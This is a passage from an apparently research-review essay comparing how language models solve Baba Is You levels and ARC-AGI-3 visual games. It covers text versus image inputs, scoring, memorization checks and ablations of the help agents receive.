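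Models then improved quickly. In July 2026, Migdał and Grabowski tested models on levels from the original game through a text interface (*Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight opening levels in each of three attempts, and 13 of 14 levels in the second stage with one attempt per level. A streamer who played the game on its release day also solved the remaining level. He took about a quarter of Fable 5's time and a thirteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison somewhat favours him, because he could apply what he learned on one level to the next, while the models started each level afresh.

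Several other models soon caught up. Migdał (2026), in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lists 15 second-stage levels. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved 14, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 13. None of the 14 models in the table solved the bonus level, Sunken Temple.

Models may have memorized solutions to a popular game from 2019, so Migdał and Grabowski used Fable 5 to search all 522 winning runs for recalled solutions. The models often recognized the game and recalled some of its mechanics, but only one winning run included a recalled walkthrough. The walkthrough was for the wrong level, and the model then won by ordinary search. In *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, Migdał and Grabowski also found no sign of known solutions in a later set of runs.

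### What the text supplies

Presenting the board as text can remove a large part of the problem. In *Baba is Eval*'s format, each cell contains a label such as "baba" for the character or "text_baba" for the word block. Unlike the small convolutional agent, the model doesn't have to find the blocks, read their letters or tell a word from the object it names.

A language model given the board as text still has to work out how the labels are arranged. On one board, the labels for BABA IS YOU are next to each other on a single line, which makes them easy for the model to read in sequence. FLAG IS DEFEAT runs down a column of the same board, so its three labels are on separate lines with other cells between them. The model has to match their columns to discover that they form a rule.

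An agent can also learn which object it controls without reading the rule about YOU. The interface that Migdał and Grabowski built lists what changed after each move, so a single move is enough to identify that object. Solving a level is therefore not a pure test of reading the rule. However, this shortcut does not explain success on whole levels, since many of them require the player to take rules apart and build new ones.

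Success in these games therefore shows that a system can work out a configural rule when it knows English, receives labelled blocks and can test its ideas, but not that a network readily learns such a rule from pixels and reward. Researchers could separate these effects by running the same levels as labelled text and as screenshots to test vision, then replacing the words with unfamiliar symbols to remove the help from English.

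*BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2025) came close to the first comparison by testing models on 40 Baba Is AI levels with a text description, then with an image added. With the image, GPT-4o's average progress fell from 34% to 19% and the largest Llama model's fell from 44% to 22%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's stayed at about 32%. But the text listed the active rules, so the models didn't have to infer them from the layout. The drop therefore shows that an unnecessary image distracted some models, not that they couldn't read rules from it. These models are also far behind current ones.

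### Images in ARC-AGI-3

Newer evidence on images comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to explore each game and infer its goal. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player must cover every yellow target. In such a game, an agent must work out relations between objects from the effects of its actions.

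The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person needs h actions and the agent needs a, the score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. Earlier in 2026, leading models scored almost nothing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on games that are not public. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model".

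The usual input is text, but this text is very different from a labelled board. It consists of 64 rows of 64 numbers, each standing for the colour of one cell, and nothing marks where an object begins or ends. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, replaced the numbers with a picture and then added other kinds of help. These are the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, with each row adding to the one above:

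| Input and help | Score |
|---|---|
| Numbers, official set-up | 13.3 |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.3 |
| More actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.8 |
| Written notes | 70.1 |
| Access to all earlier pictures, with zoom | 94.1 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0 |

Claude Opus 5 scored a perfect 100 with the full set of tools and used 57% fewer actions than first-time human players. So current models can work out unfamiliar visual rules from pictures without anyone labelling the objects.

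When Han and colleagues put the numbers back into the complete system, it scored about as well as with pictures, though it took slightly more actions. Pictures may therefore not have been the decisive change that the first two rows suggest. A board takes up roughly 4,000 tokens as numbers and about 308 as a picture, so part of the early gain may have come from leaving more room for the history of the game. With good enough access to that history, GPT-5.6 Sol could apparently recover the objects from either form.

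A smaller comparison also favoured pictures. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the opening level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. When given the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. When given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. Adding a description of the layout and the ability to run code reduced this to 6, compared with about 10 for a person. Each condition had only one trial, so the exact differences mean little.

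On a harder level, the same model used up all its actions on irrelevant objects when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions after receiving a briefing on what each object did. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and failed only at perception. But the briefing also explained the game's mechanics and how the objects depended on each other, which cannot be seen in a single picture. It therefore gave the model part of the rule as well as the objects' roles, which role injection had similarly supplied in the grid game.

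Banwait also wrote a program that analyses a board before the model sees it. On 23 games he had not used to develop it, the program reconstructed every cell correctly but identified objects' roles correctly only 6% to 50% of the time. His agent therefore tests each proposed role with a single action.
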